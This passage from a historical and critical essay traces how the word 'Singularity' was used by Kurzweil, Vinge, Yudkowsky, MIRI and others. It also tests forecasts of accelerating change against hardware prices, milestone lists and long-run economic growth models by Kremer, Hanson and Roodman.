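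Kurzweil accepted that powerful hardware would not be enough for human-level AI. To create the software, he favoured copying the brain's design, eventually by using billions of tiny robots to scan the brain from inside its blood vessels. He also suggested that computers might read all the world's books and journals, which is much closer to how developers train language models in 2026. It is too early to judge his 2029 forecast.

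### Milestones from the first stars to the internet

Kurzweil also applies his law to the history of life and the universe. In the 2005 book he supports this with charts on which each dot is an important event, such as the first multicellular life or the printing press. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. In the best-known versions both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The dots lie close to a straight line that runs down to the present.

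Such a line can appear without any acceleration. Suppose one notable event has happened every year since the world began, and a historian lists those from 1,024 years ago, 512 years ago, 256, 128 and so on, because she knows and cares more about the recent past. The gap after each event is half its age, so the events form a straight line on log-log axes. The line reflects only how her attention fades with distance in time. It also always ends on the day she makes the list, so to a historian in 1500 who chose events the same way, they would have seemed to accelerate towards 1500.

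Kurzweil replied to critics who suspected him of choosing convenient events by plotting fifteen lists that other people had made, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which squeezes the history of the universe into one year. The lists disagree on many events but show the same trend. This is a good answer to the critics' charge, but it doesn't remove the bias towards the recent past that the lists probably share, since the people who made them lived at the same time and older events leave less evidence.

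One of the charts uses data from Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected 302 dates from thirteen lists, the last his own. He explains that only Sagan's list and his own cover the twentieth century, and that the calendar format distorts Sagan's recent dates. The right-hand end of the line, where any present acceleration would appear, therefore depends largely on what Modis thought important.

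Modis merged the dates into 28 "canonical" milestones by sorting them into time intervals that widen logarithmically into the past. Because the dates do bunch together, he chose the widths so that each interval contained one cluster. But intervals that widen this way also push the merged milestones towards the even spacing on a logarithmic scale that the imaginary historian produced.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

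The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev took the milestones at face value and asked which curve they follow. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, replaced each gap with its reciprocal, the number of milestones per year, and obtained

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The equation accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data. It gives about one major shift per thousand years around 29 CE and one per century around 1829. Korotayev points out that this is a hyperbola, although Kurzweil consistently called the pattern exponential. The chart therefore contradicts Kurzweil's own model, in which growth stays finite at every date.

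Korotayev then repeated the analysis with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Panov used none of Modis's sources, relied largely on Russian science, and chose fewer events, many of them different. The best fit was again a hyperbola, this time with a singularity in 2027. Korotayev considers the agreement strong evidence of a real law of evolution on earth.

The agreement is striking, but the historian's list gives the same kind of equation. Each gap in her list is half the event's age, so the rate is 2 divided by the age, and the year of her list replaces 2029 in the equation. Panov and Modis could have worked independently and still left out more events from the distant past in the same way. Both compiled their lists within a few years of 2000 and ended them with events of the late twentieth century, so it is not surprising that their dates are close.

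The equation also predicts that further milestones of the same rank would follow the internet, which Modis dated to 1995, in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. People can now check this, but the result depends on what they count as a milestone. An enthusiast could match most of these dates to AI systems, while a sceptic could leave them all empty. Korotayev himself does not expect the curve to continue. He thinks the singularity date more likely marks an inflection point, after which the pace of global evolution will slow in the long term.

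### Modis's bell curve

Modis had drawn a similar conclusion from his own data in 2002. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all his milestones were equally important, so the complexity each one adds is a constant divided by the time until the next one. His graphs of rising complexity are therefore calculated entirely from the shrinking gaps between milestones.

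Modis fitted two curves to the complexity added by each milestone, using the milestone's number in place of its date. One was an exponential, and the other was the bell-shaped curve that gives the growth rate of a logistic. The logistic version fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, and it put the fastest change at around 1990. Neither curve fitted badly enough to be ruled out.

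In Modis's exponential version, each gap between milestones is 47% of the one before. The gaps after 1995 are therefore 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0 and so on, and all of them add up to about 25 years. Growth that is exponential from milestone to milestone is hyperbolic in calendar time, and this curve had a finite-time singularity in about 2020. In his update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis notes that the curve predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The logistic curve put the next milestone in about 2033.

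In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) has since accepted AI, together with big data and social media, as a milestone, dated 2023. That is 28 years after the internet. The logistic forecast was 38 years and the exponential forecast was 13, so the logistic was closer, but ten years too late. The two previous gaps on his new list are both 46 years, so by his own dates change was still speeding up, although he had placed its peak in 1990.

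Modis's new fit moves the peak to about the present and puts the next milestone around 2050. The data include only milestones up to the internet and show no decline, so the predicted decline comes from his choice of a bell-shaped curve. Ceilings are hard to estimate early, even when they certainly exist. Fisher and Severini recall that Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92%.

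Kurzweil replied to Modis that they disagreed only about how long the S-curves would take to level off. This is a large concession, because a list of past milestones cannot show whether the curve will level off.

### Computers and ocean crossings

Predicted prices are easier to check than predicted milestones. Kurzweil's formula for computing predicted that $1,000 would buy one human brain's worth of calculation, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, in about 2023. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card that cost $1,999, or about $1,100 in 2001 dollars. It does about 105 trillion calculations per second with ordinary 32-bit numbers. At that rate, $1,000 in 2001 dollars bought about one two-hundredth of the computing power Kurzweil predicted, two years after his date.

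He assumed that the later machines would do the simpler calculations of neural networks, so a more generous measure is fairer. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the same card, using very coarse 4-bit numbers and assuming that the chip can skip half the multiplications. Even that figure is only about a seventh of his forecast, and the card's price does not include the rest of the computer.

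Measured from the value of Kurzweil's curve in 2000, calculations per dollar have still increased almost 40,000-fold with 32-bit numbers, doubling every 20 months, and about a millionfold on the generous measure, doubling every 15 months. But Kurzweil said that the doubling time was already down to a year and would keep shrinking. Computing kept improving roughly exponentially, but the second exponential did not appear. Companies spent far more on computing than in 2001, as he expected, so his model implies that prices should have fallen faster and faster.

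Kurzweil's paradigms did not get shorter either. By his own dates, the four before the integrated circuit lasted from the 1890 US census to about 1958, and integrated circuits have now lasted as long as those four combined. Manufacturers stack some chips in layers, which could count as the start of his three-dimensional paradigm, but this has not made the curve steeper.

Outside computing, it is often unclear what to measure. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) lists the quantities that different authors describe as accelerating, including intelligence, calculations per dollar, economic growth and the flow of energy through matter. One of these can accelerate while another stays constant.

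The Atlantic crossing, which Henry Adams used for his law of acceleration, is also a simple test of Kurzweil's law. In 1905 the fastest liners took a little over five days. If their power had continued to double every decade, a liner of 1952 would have had about 780,000 horsepower. The fastest one ever built, the *United States*, entered service that year with about 240,000 and crossed in three and a half days. Jet airliners took over from 1958 and cut the journey to about seven hours. So far this is what Kurzweil would expect, with one technology levelling off and a much faster one replacing it. From the 1970s Concorde, a supersonic airliner, crossed in about three and a half hours. Its operators retired it in 2003 without a successor, and the journey again takes about as long as in 1958.

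Fisher and Severini mention farming and cancer research as other fields where progress has slowed. Kurzweil could reply that his law is clearest in information technology, where he said it "can be measured with remarkable precision", and the falling cost of reading DNA supports him there. But in the same sentence he wrote that the law applies to all of technology. If it holds only for information technology, computers could keep improving exponentially without the general acceleration in which AI was supposed to be one stage.

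## How movements and institutions used the word

Kurzweil's books brought the Singularity to a large public, but a small movement, the Extropians, had been discussing it since about 1990. The Extropians, who debated Vinge's ideas in 1998, had a magazine from 1988, an institute from 1990 and an email list from 1991, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. Max More, a philosopher who co-founded the institute, kept a list of the movement's new words. In its third version, More (2001) defined the Singularity as a point or short period when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", so that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. He credited the term to Vinge and dated it to 1986, the year of *Marooned in Realtime*. But Vinge thought superhuman minds were the essence of the Singularity, while More treated AI as one of several possible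 causes, along with nanotechnology and brain science.

Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* defines the Singularity differently, as the time when technological progress is fastest. New technology such as farming feeds more people, more people invent things faster, and this continues until the laws of physics slow it down. Progress must then have a fastest moment, which is "singular" only in that it happens once. By this definition, a Singularity is almost certain, but people living through it might not notice anything special. The FAQ also mentions Vinge's version and objects that a limit to foresight would keep receding as people approached it.

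According to the FAQ, the most common guess was that the Singularity would begin in about 2035. A calculation from 1998 supports this. The brain handles about 10^17 bits per second. A hundred PCs, which together cost as much as hiring one engineer, handled about 2 × 10^12, roughly 50,000 times less. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the gap would close after about 32 years, in 2030. The calculation leaves out software, as such estimates usually did. It also has little to do with the FAQ's definition, which concerns when progress is fastest rather than when computers match brains.

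### From believers to activists

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. Yudkowsky, in an account quoted on the Alignment Forum, says he wanted to build a movement, asked Plus for "ownership of the word", and redefined it "to involve activism". He announced a mailing list in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) and approved each subscriber himself.

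At 20, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian in *The Singularitarian Principles* as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and "works to that end". He rated helping when a chance came up as 25%, looking for chances as 50%, and full-scale planning as 80%. People who took the Singularity to mean a drastic change caused by faster technological progress could join too, because he thought beliefs about its nature should make little difference to what people did.

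That is doubtful. People who expect general progress to bring the Singularity have reason to support science and economic growth, while those who expect machines to improve themselves have reason to work on those machines. Yudkowsky chose to work on the machines. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), an email sent the same day, he announced a plan to reach the Singularity through open-source AI, with a target date of 2010. *The Plan to Singularity* itself explains why 2005 would be better.

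Much of the plan was soon obsolete because Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Brian and Sabine Atkins as co-founders. Yudkowsky had once been sure that a superintelligent machine would be "super-ethical". By the time he revised the *Principles* in April 2001, he was less confident and had begun working on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with reliably benevolent goals. Ten years later the Institute described its purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe.

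### Three schools

The Institute also held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In September 2007, the month of the second Summit, Yudkowsky complained on the Institute's blog (now the MIRI blog) that people were mixing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He divided these ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

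He put Kurzweil in the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so people who base their expectations on their own lifetimes expect too little change. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

The event horizon school was Vinge's. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will make a future that differs from the present in kind, not just in having better gadgets. Its strong claim is that the future after such minds exist is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can predict what a mind more intelligent than their own will do.

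Yudkowsky placed Good and himself in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until the machines reach physical limits. If the average is 0.9, the first improvement leads to ten in total, including itself, whereas at 1.1 each round of improvements is larger than the last.

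Yudkowsky thought the core claims supported one another but the strong claims tended to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because it predicts a world shaped by minds that nobody can predict. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because those minds should improve technology faster than the old trend. The strong event horizon and explosion claims conflict with each other too, though he gave no example of this. If the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict that a rapid rise to superintelligence will follow.

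Some of these conflicts disappear if the claims apply to different periods. Technology could follow a smooth curve until someone builds the first superhuman machine, and an explosion could begin after that. Vinge held roughly this position in 1993, so *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) is right to put him in both the intelligence explosion and event horizon schools.

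Yudkowsky called the event horizon the original meaning, which fits Vinge's 1983 column. In a 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, which he quoted in *Re: What is the singularity?*, he had written that the word first described a mathematical function going to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, then a failure to understand the future, and finally infinities again. The first step is doubtful, because Ulam's sentence mentions neither a function nor infinity.

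### Sandberg's nine definitions

Two years later, Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings of the word in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He thought most of them belonged to three main groups, which he traced to Bostrom's 1998 comment on Vinge. The table compares his meanings with Yudkowsky's schools.

| Meaning of "Singularity" | A proponent | Nearest school |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential or faster growth of technology | Kurzweil | Accelerating change |
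| Better technology speeds up the development of technology | Gary Flake, a computer scientist | Accelerating change |
| Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good | Intelligence explosion |
| Superintelligence appears | Singularity Institute | Intelligence explosion or event horizon |
| The future becomes impossible to predict | Vinge | Event horizon |
| Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist | None |
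| Growing complexity makes society unstable and causes a crisis | Didier Sornette, a physicist | None |
| Growth passes its fastest point and begins to slow | Modis | None |
| Progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Few, if any | None |

Yudkowsky had deliberately left out the Extropians' idea of the Singularity as the point when progress is fastest, arguing that it was only a definition, with no premises or consequences. The FAQ did give premises, namely the feedback between population and invention and the limits set by physics, but he was right that little followed from them.

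Sandberg regretted that the word led people to expect a mathematical singularity and then dismiss the idea as physically impossible. He also described a case, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which superintelligence arrives without any acceleration. In it, machine intelligence rises by one point a year from zero, and all humans score between 100 and 105. The machines are worse than everyone for a century, then pass the whole human range in five years. People would probably experience this steady improvement as a sudden leap.

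The definitions also differ over who becomes superintelligent. Eden complains that "singularity" can refer to machines that may be among the greatest threats to human existence, or to enhanced humans who have overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Vinge had included both. A newspaper reader who sees the word without an explanation cannot tell whether the writer is describing a danger or a hope.

### Why the Institute changed its name

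The Singularity Institute began to prefer Good's term before it gave up its own name. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) introduced the subject as an "intelligence explosion" and mentioned "the Singularity" as a name later authors had given it. They suspected AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, not "a hardware problem that will fall to Moore's Law". They also said they were interested in rational analysis, "not storytelling". This set them apart from Kurzweil, though they still hoped for a "positive Singularity".

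Others at the Institute tried to save the word by narrowing its meaning. Danaylov quotes Michael Anissimov, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, who insisted that the Singularity meant a greater-than-human intelligence accelerating progress, not life extension, biotechnology, nanotechnology or "flying cars and other generalized future hype".

By then Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had also founded Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California to prepare future leaders for accelerating change. Despite their similar names, the university and the Singularity Institute belonged to different schools of thought.

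In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the Summit, and the Institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. On 30 January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers had told the Institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". The new name also suited its shift towards technical research, since it had handed over the Summit and passed its rationality training to another organisation. When the new website opened in February, MIRI described this shift as a move away from "movement-building". The January announcement does not complain that "Singularity" had lost its meaning or sounded religious, though the worry about partisan names comes close.

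Near the start of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that people had used "singularity" confusedly in many senses and that the word had acquired an almost millenarian aura. He preferred more precise terms and said he was interested in an intelligence explosion, particularly machine superintelligence.

The two terms suited researchers who worried about AI because each makes a more limited claim. "Superintelligence" describes a result, so researchers can study how to control such a machine without deciding how quickly people will build it. The term doesn't by itself remove Eden's ambiguity, because Bostrom's definition from the 1990s left open whether the superior mind was a computer or living brain tissue. "Intelligence explosion" describes a cause, which researchers can divide into parts. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by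 AI software alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to speed up chip production too. The distinction is useful because training new software takes less time than building a chip factory, so the software loop has the shortest delays.

Fisher and Severini doubt that the change went deep. They think some writers kept the movement's assumptions but dropped its language to escape the mysticism of Kurzweil's account of history. This may be true of writers who still regard superintelligence as the destination of history. The criticism is less fair to the 2010 paper, which made no prediction about when the explosion would come or whether it would go well.

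### The rapture of the nerds

Scholars and journalists have often compared belief in the Singularity to religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those apocalypses, people feel alienated in the present world, expect a new one, and hope to enter it in purified bodies. In the books, computers that hold uploaded minds replace the purified bodies.

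The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn grew up as an evangelical Christian. Fisher and Severini report that in *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021) she found strong similarities, and perhaps a direct historical link, between the Singularitarians and Teilhard de Chardin, who thought evolution was leading towards a final union of minds.

In 2018 the anthropologist Beth Singler compared "Roko's basilisk" with Pascal's wager. Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Both arguments rely on a stake so large that even a small probability seems enough to justify acting on it.

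Plenty of evidence supports these comparisons. *The Singularitarian Principles* has a section called "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god, and offers hope of "life without bound, without end". Kurzweil called the Singularity humanity's destiny. He answered "Not yet" when the makers of a documentary about his life asked him whether God exists.

But the same *Principles* define the Singularity as a natural event that people bring about with technology. Yudkowsky asked anyone who identified it with a religious apocalypse to keep quiet about that, and suggested that people who wanted Armageddon call themselves "Armageddonists". In September 2000 someone proposed calling believers "Eliezerarians", and Yudkowsky replied, "This is not a cult." He had already answered a similar suggestion in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, writing that nobody cared what he or Vinge thought unless one of them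 happened to be right.

The best reply to the religious reading is that the origin of a belief does not determine whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the idea because it resembled the biblical creation. Astronomers later accepted that the universe had a hot, dense beginning because they detected the radiation it left behind. Von Foerster's population curve, by contrast, came from equations and census estimates but turned out to be wrong.

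The comparison with religion gives people a reason to examine forecasts carefully, since someone who hopes to live forever may be too quick to believe that the technology will arrive in time. It also counts against any argument that history has a purpose. It does little to weaken Good's argument, because people can check its steps without knowing what he hoped for. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan introduced Yudkowsky as a smart man with preposterous beliefs and compared him to a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. The comparison with the geneticist does not show which step in the argument about machines is wrong. Eden has complained that such ridicule replaced debate. Yudkowsky called it "Apocalyptism", which he described as a fourth meaning of the Singularity that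 people invent after reading a blog post about a newspaper article.

### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini see the dispute mainly as a disagreement about history. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. According to Fisher and Severini, the two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside living things, how far ahead people can predict technology, and what path technical progress follows. Expertise in current AI does not settle these questions, so Fisher and Severini want historians and others to count as experts too.

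As part of their evidence, Fisher and Severini cite a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He said that mood explains the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI, and that he was "mildly depressed" himself. But his remark is about whether AI will do good or harm, a question they say they are setting aside.

Fisher and Severini's argument works well for Kurzweil and Modis, who looked at much the same milestones and disagreed about whether the curve would level off. It works less well for the intelligence explosion. Whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier or harder to find is a question about research, and people can collect evidence on it without a theory of history. Their stronger point is that belief in a coming transformation puts pressure on companies and governments to achieve it first, so the belief can start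 a race even if it is false.

### The word returns

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes its opening: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He also quotes Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI and had said on 23 February, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity."

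Both men used the image of the event horizon, but neither used it as Vinge did. Klainerman, who has proved theorems about black holes, explains that the horizon marks a point of no return. Vinge was more interested in the fact that nobody outside can see in. Altman was fairly confident about what lay ahead, and predicted AI systems with new insights in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. He described progress as one smooth exponential curve, which is the language of accelerating change. He also wrote that AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", an idea from the intelligence explosion school. His essay therefore mixes all three schools. The word "gentle" fits the physics, since a person falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon. Musk's sentence shares only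 a metaphor with the event horizon school.

Klainerman accepts that AI systems can improve parts of their own learning machinery, but sees nothing close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compares this with research on the origin of life, in which chemists have made many components of a cell but have never made a living cell from simple chemicals. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a few working parts as a complete loop of self-improvement. But an explosion need not begin with machines that work alone. In Moravec's mixed model, people and computers do research together, and computing power still reaches infinity.

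Company leaders and governments also used narrower terms in 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This is the core claim of the intelligence explosion school, but it doesn't commit him to the school's strong claim, because a loop whose gains shrink with every round is also recursive.

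The US government preferred "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and leading technology companies had signed a voluntary accord under that name, and Axios reported the same month that the US had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The term "super intelligence" matches Sandberg's definition of the Singularity as the appearance of superintelligence, but does not refer to acceleration, feedback or the limits of prediction.

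## Population, ideas and output over the long run

Economists can roughly check Ulam's claim of "ever accelerating progress" against the historical record. Technology has no natural unit, but for most of history better technology fed more people, so economists use population as a stand-in. For recent centuries, they use total output instead.

By this measure the phrase was accurate when Ulam wrote it. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) uses estimates going back a million years. World population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by about 0.04% a year from then to the time of Christ, by 0.07% to 1600, and by 2% in the 1960s. Von Neumann and Ulam had their conversation just before population growth peaked. The rate has since fallen by about half, so extending the acceleration into the future requires knowing what caused it.

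### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's doomsday equation assumed that larger populations cooperate better. Kremer replaced this assumption with a mechanism from growth economics. A plough takes the same effort to invent whether a thousand people use the design or a billion, and one farmer's use of the design doesn't limit another's. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

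His simplest model has four steps:

1. Output is Y = Ap^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The amount of land is fixed, so α is less than 1, and doubling the number of people less than doubles output. Income per person is Y/p, or Ap^(α−1), which falls as population rises.
2. Population grows when income is above a certain level, close to subsistence, and shrinks when income is below it. It therefore settles where income equals that level, which makes p proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If 1 − α is one-third, population rises with the cube of technology, and a 10% improvement supports 33% more people.
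3. Each person produces ideas at the same rate g, so technology grows at the rate gp.
4. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is gp/(1−α).

The growth rate is proportional to the population, which is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1. Kremer found roughly this pattern in the data. In his main regression, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year. When he estimated ε from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4.

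The model does not predict that populous countries will grow faster than small ones. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) although it has fewer people, because Belgians can use inventions from everywhere. To test the model, Kremer needed societies that could not learn from each other.

### Regions cut off by the rising sea

Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had joined the continents and some islands. Five regions then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If they started with similar technology and population densities, the largest region had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

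| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | the most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles |
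| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 | the inhabitants had died out |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by area. If size made no difference, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. Tasmanians even lost the knowledge of how to make bone tools, which archaeologists have found there from earlier times.

This is good evidence that small isolated groups struggle to advance, or even to keep what they know. It is weaker evidence for the exact law, since the regions differed in more than size. Jared Diamond, the geographer whose work on Tasmania Kremer relied on, later argued that Eurasia was ahead largely because it had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

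The model matched the order of the regions better than their actual population densities. Kremer chose the value of g/(1−α) that gave the right density for the Old World, but with this value the model predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of his estimate. This value was about six times the one from his main regression, and it implied that the Old World's population would become infinite about 73 years after 1500. Kremer called his assumptions "heroic" and found it surprising that such a crude model came as close as it did.

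### Hanson's growth modes

A smooth hyperbola is only one way to read the record. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided history into long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by transitions to a much faster rate. He used total world output instead of population. In the version of May 2000 he obtained these modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
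|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The first row measures brain size rather than output. Hanson included it because an economy had to wait for animals with large brains. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and he attributed the difference from 6.3 years to a slow change from farming to industry that was still only half complete. Farming had replaced hunting more abruptly because the two competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

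Each mode grew roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. If a fourth human mode followed the same pattern, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A later version, Hanson (2000), put the next doubling time in days. The date of the next transition was less certain. It could be 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on what Hanson assumed the modes had in common, and the first two dates had already passed.

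Hanson explains the jumps by proposing that a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size. It can then exist on a small scale long before it affects the economy as a whole. His possible example is the number of scientific journals, which had doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when the world economy took a century to double.

His curve fitted the data with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the sequence of modes has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Three ratios between modes are also a very small sample for predicting a fourth. Growth since then has been slower than Hanson's curve implied. At the halfway point in 2020, the growth rate should have been the average of the farming and industrial rates, about 5.5% a year, but world output doubled between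 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.6% a year.

### Roodman's random paths

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) returned to the smooth curve but added chance. Roodman worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In his model, the growth rate tends to rise with output, but random shocks push output up or down and so affect all later growth. A plague can therefore delay later growth, and a lucky run of inventions can bring it forward.

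He fitted the model to estimates of world output from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. He used the fitted model to simulate alternative histories. Of the first twenty, one had output reaching infinity before 3000 BC, and others had still not reached it by AD 5000. The median date for reaching infinity was 1527. When he started the simulations from actual output in 2019, the median moved to 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

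Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to earlier data and comparing its predictions with later output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in about 90% of the simulated paths, so growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted. All four figures since 1990 were unusually low. These runs of errors in the same direction suggest that growth has changed in ways that random shocks around one smooth curve do not explain.

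The recent errors also affect the date. Roodman estimated ε at about 0.55. With that value, the formula for the blow-up date implies that an economy 28 years from infinity should already be growing by about 6.5% a year. Starting from the actual rate of about 3.6% moves the date to about 2069, and even that assumes growth will start accelerating again.

Roodman did not expect output to become infinite, because new technology takes time to spread and that delay is enough to prevent a singularity. Output could still become enormous. When he tried a version of the model in which production uses up natural resources faster than sunlight renews them, output shot up and then collapsed. He took the model's good fit to the past as a sign that the human economy is unstable, rather than as a forecast of endless growth.

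### How much the early figures can bear

Both readings depend on ancient population figures that are estimates, not counts. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reported that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC went back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He found clear evidence that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but almost none that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A single jump in growth explained the evidence at least as well. Archaeological datasets, which he thought better founded, were weakly in tension with the hyperbolic trend.

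It is unclear whether population grew faster between the time of Christ and 1500 than in the previous 10,000 years, because the estimates in Kremer's tables disagree. His main series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million at the time of Christ and 425 million in 1500, so growth rose from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. But his appendix also lists estimates by the demographer John Durand, whose midpoints are 300 million at the time of Christ and 510 million in 1500. With Durand's figures and the same starting point, growth fell from 0.043% to 0.035%.

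In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the data for these centuries were probably too noisy to use. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration without supporting the alternative. A model with three separate exponentials has more numbers to adjust, so it must fit the data better to be equally credible. It also fits badly after 1500, when the data are best, because growth kept rising for centuries instead of jumping once.

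Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether ε equals 1, while any value above zero leads to a singularity. He agreed that growth may speed up in episodes, but pointed out that this does not rule out a singularity. By Hanson's ratios, a growth mode in which the economy doubled every two weeks would give way to one in which it doubled every two hours or so, and in the next it would double in about a minute. If every mode lasted a similar number of doublings, infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time.

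Holden Karnofsky's *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, published on Cold Takes, treats as undisputed only that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it. This supports the claim that growth accelerated, but leaves open whether the acceleration was one long process or a few unusual events. The evidence for Kremer's mechanism is in one respect stronger than the evidence for his curve, because the comparison of isolated regions does not depend on knowing when growth sped up.

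### Why output stopped producing researchers

Kremer's loop works only while population keeps up with technology, and eventually population cannot. If 1 − α is one-third, technological progress of 1% a year can support population growth of 3% a year. World population has never grown much faster than 2% a year. Once technology could support faster population growth than actually occurred, income per person had to rise.

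In the fuller version of his model, Kremer assumed that population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls once they are richer. As wages rise, parents give up more income for each hour they spend on children, and families spend more on educating each child. Because rising income eventually breaks the loop, the model can explain the end of hyperbolic growth without famine, war or any failure of invention.

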